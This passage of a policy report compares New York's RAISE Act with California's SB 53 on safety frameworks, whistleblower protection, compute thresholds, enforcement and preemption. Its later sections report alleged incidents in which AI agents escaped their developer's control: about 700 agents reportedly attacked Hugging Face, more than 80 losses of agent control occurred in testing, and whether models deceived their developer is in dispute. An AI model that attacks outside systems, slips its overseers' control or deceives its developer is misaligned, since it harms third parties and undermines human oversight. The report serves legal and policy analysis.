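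Federal opposition could also make DIGIT cautious. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Each new rule would give the federal government or a developer something else to challenge.

The office does not appear to have used its rulemaking power yet. News coverage of the September and November announcements mentions no draft rules. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in December through the ordinary process could not be final when the act takes effect. Developers will start 2027 with the requirements in the statute, and any stricter ones will depend on what the small, new office proposes.

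## Safety plans, whistleblowers and starting dates

The heaviest duty that New York places on large developers from 1 January 2027 is to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, which California already requires. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the framework's ten subjects, while the codified New York section, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

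### How much the wording changes

The sponsors fought for these words, and City & State listed them among the lawmakers' wins. The sponsors argue that an approach can be just a general attitude, while handling a risk means doing something about it. The California Assembly's privacy committee gave this argument some support in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, writing that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

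The frameworks that the two laws require cover the same list of subjects. The main difference is that New York's clause adds the words "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as "identical" and leaves those words out of its summary of the clause. A New York court would probably give them some effect, because legislators added them on purpose while copying nearly everything else in the sentence.

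One of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors. Suppose a developer published this (invented) passage about it:

We base our use of external assessment on risk. Where appropriate, qualified third parties help us evaluate our most capable models and the effectiveness of our safeguards.

This tells the reader how the company approaches outside assessment, so it might satisfy California. It would probably fail in New York, because a reader cannot tell which models outsiders will see, how long they will have, or what the company will do if they find a problem. In a more detailed version, the company might promise to give two outside teams three weeks with any model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold, and to answer their findings in writing before release.

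The extra detail has legal consequences. Both states can fine a large developer that does not publish a "compliant" framework, and New York's attorney general could argue that a vague one does not comply. It is also easier to prove that a company has broken a specific plan. A company that promised assessors three weeks and gave them four days has plainly broken its plan, but it is hard to prove that a company failed to do something "where appropriate".

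Still, a developer can describe a weak practice in detail. It could even explain at length why it uses no outside assessors. The act does not define "in detail", so the phrase will mean little until the New York office writes a rule or the attorney general brings a case.

California may also end up expecting more detail than the text of SB 53 suggests. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Developers will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case Californians can also read any detail New York obtains.

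### California's whistleblower chapter

Neither law provides for routine inspections, so a developer's own employees are the most likely to notice that it is ignoring its framework. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 has a chapter on protecting them.

The California chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons would qualify. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result probably would not. Legislators removed contractors before passing the chapter, according to the Assembly committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

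A covered employee may disclose that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe either claim. The disclosure can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES.

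Frontier developers, large or small, may not retaliate against an employee for such a disclosure or use a policy or contract to prevent one. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. The company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

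In court, the rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose an evaluator tells the attorney general that her company skipped tests its framework promised, and two months later the company dismisses her, citing budget cuts. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

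The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Some of this repeats older California law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, with the same burden of proof. GovBuddy's text of SB 53 expressly preserves that section for employees outside the narrow definition. The new chapter mainly adds the anonymous channel and protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that may not violate any law.

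### What New York already protects

New York employees also have some protection. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, in the wording posted by Ithaca College, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects employees who testify in an investigation or refuse to take part in the activity. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final RAISE Act, leaves rights under other laws intact. From January, an employee who reports a suspected breach of the RAISE Act to the new office can therefore rely on section 740.

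| | California's AI chapter | New York's section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| People it protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any role, and many independent contractors |
| Dangers they can report | Those resulting from a catastrophic risk | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Violations they can report | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law, rule or regulation |
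| Outside recipients | The attorney general and federal authorities | Any public body |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required |
| Employer's defence | Clear and convincing evidence of legitimate reasons | Proof of other grounds, with no such higher standard |

New York's general law therefore protects more people than California's AI chapter and lets them report more. The engineer who saw the falsified test result would have a better claim under section 740 than under California's chapter. An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay and legal costs.

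California's chapter is stronger in other ways. Section 740 does not expressly forbid contracts that stop employees from speaking. It also normally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to alert their employer before going to a public body, which California's chapter does not require.

The RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower chapter is a real weakness, mainly because New York has no equivalent of California's anonymous reporting channel or monthly updates. But the gap is smaller than Morrison Foerster's comparison suggests, because that comparison notes the missing chapter and leaves out the protection in section 740. OpenAI and Anthropic are also headquartered in San Francisco, so many of the employees who know most about frontier models already have California's protection.

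### Models below the threshold

Most duties in both laws depend on whether a model used more than 10^26 operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced what AI can do.

Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model can still fall below it. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and neither law treats the result as a frontier model. Another 2 × 10^25 of training would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it one. But Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong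 post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. When a larger model's output helps train a smaller one, neither law expressly counts the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's total.

In both states, a developer that releases a model below the threshold does not have to publish a transparency report for it, cover it in the framework, include it in the summaries of internal risk, or report incidents involving it, however capable the model is. Anthropic would still have these duties for any model above the threshold. A commenter under the LessWrong post guessed that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold and that several of its Opus models are below it. A company that had never trained or begun to train a model above the threshold would have no duties under either law, including registration in New York.

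California's whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation" models, which have no computing threshold, while the rest of SB 53 refers to "frontier" models. If a company is a frontier developer because of one large model, its covered employees can also report catastrophic dangers from its smaller models.

McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left a serious case, the Hugging Face incident, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the OpenAI models involved were below the threshold, no incident report could have been due, so the dispute over whether the models had deceived their developer would not matter. But McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his explanation needs confirmation from OpenAI or the state.

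Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover many current models, but developers could fall below it as their methods improve. McCandlish also argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

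California is better placed to respond. Its Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of the definitions by 1 January 2027, while New York's office does not have to report until 2028. The New York office might use its rulemaking power to ask for more information sooner, but it cannot change a definition in the statute.

SB 53 requires California's reviewers to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A rule based on a test of a model's abilities does badly on the first point because nobody knows the result before training, while one based on a computing threshold does badly on the second because the leading companies usually keep their figures secret. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed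 that power.

### SB 53's first year

The RAISE Act starts exactly a year after SB 53. A developer that released a frontier model in December 2026 therefore needed a transparency report in California, but will need one in New York only if it later releases a substantially modified version.

There appears to be no official count of the frameworks that developers have published under SB 53. The law does not require developers to send their frameworks to the state or any agency to list them. A count would also overstate the law's effect, because the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53.

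The clearest public accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows why precise wording in a framework matters.

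California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a fine against anyone under SB 53. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

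Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but relied on older, more general laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

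California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

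The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money it obtained improperly and the surrender of profits. Their fines are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single breach.

If the figure of 80 is right, an investigation under general law produced more information about loss of control than SB 53's reporting rules required. New York's law has the same weakness because it copied SB 53's list of incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing the senator's broader 2024 bill and signing the narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

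### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute has overridden either law so far. President Trump's task force can sue states over their AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs a new law from Congress or a victory in court to block either one.

If Congress barred states from regulating frontier AI safety, it would probably override most of both laws, since they impose nearly the same duties. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The RAISE Act has no such provision, but the US Constitution has the same effect. General statutes such as New York's section 740 and California's Unfair Competition Law would be more likely to survive because they are not specific to AI.

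The RAISE Act has more clauses that could be challenged in court than SB 53 does: those on registration, fees and its office's power to make rules. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, and the RAISE Act has no such exception.

California's law is more open to a challenge over its geographic reach. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think SB 53 may apply outside California because it has no express territorial limit, so a challenger could argue that the state is regulating business elsewhere. On balance, New York's law seems somewhat easier to challenge, but the clauses most at risk are the ones New York added to California's text. Both laws are severable, so if a court struck down New York's registration system, the duties to publish a framework and report incidents could remain.
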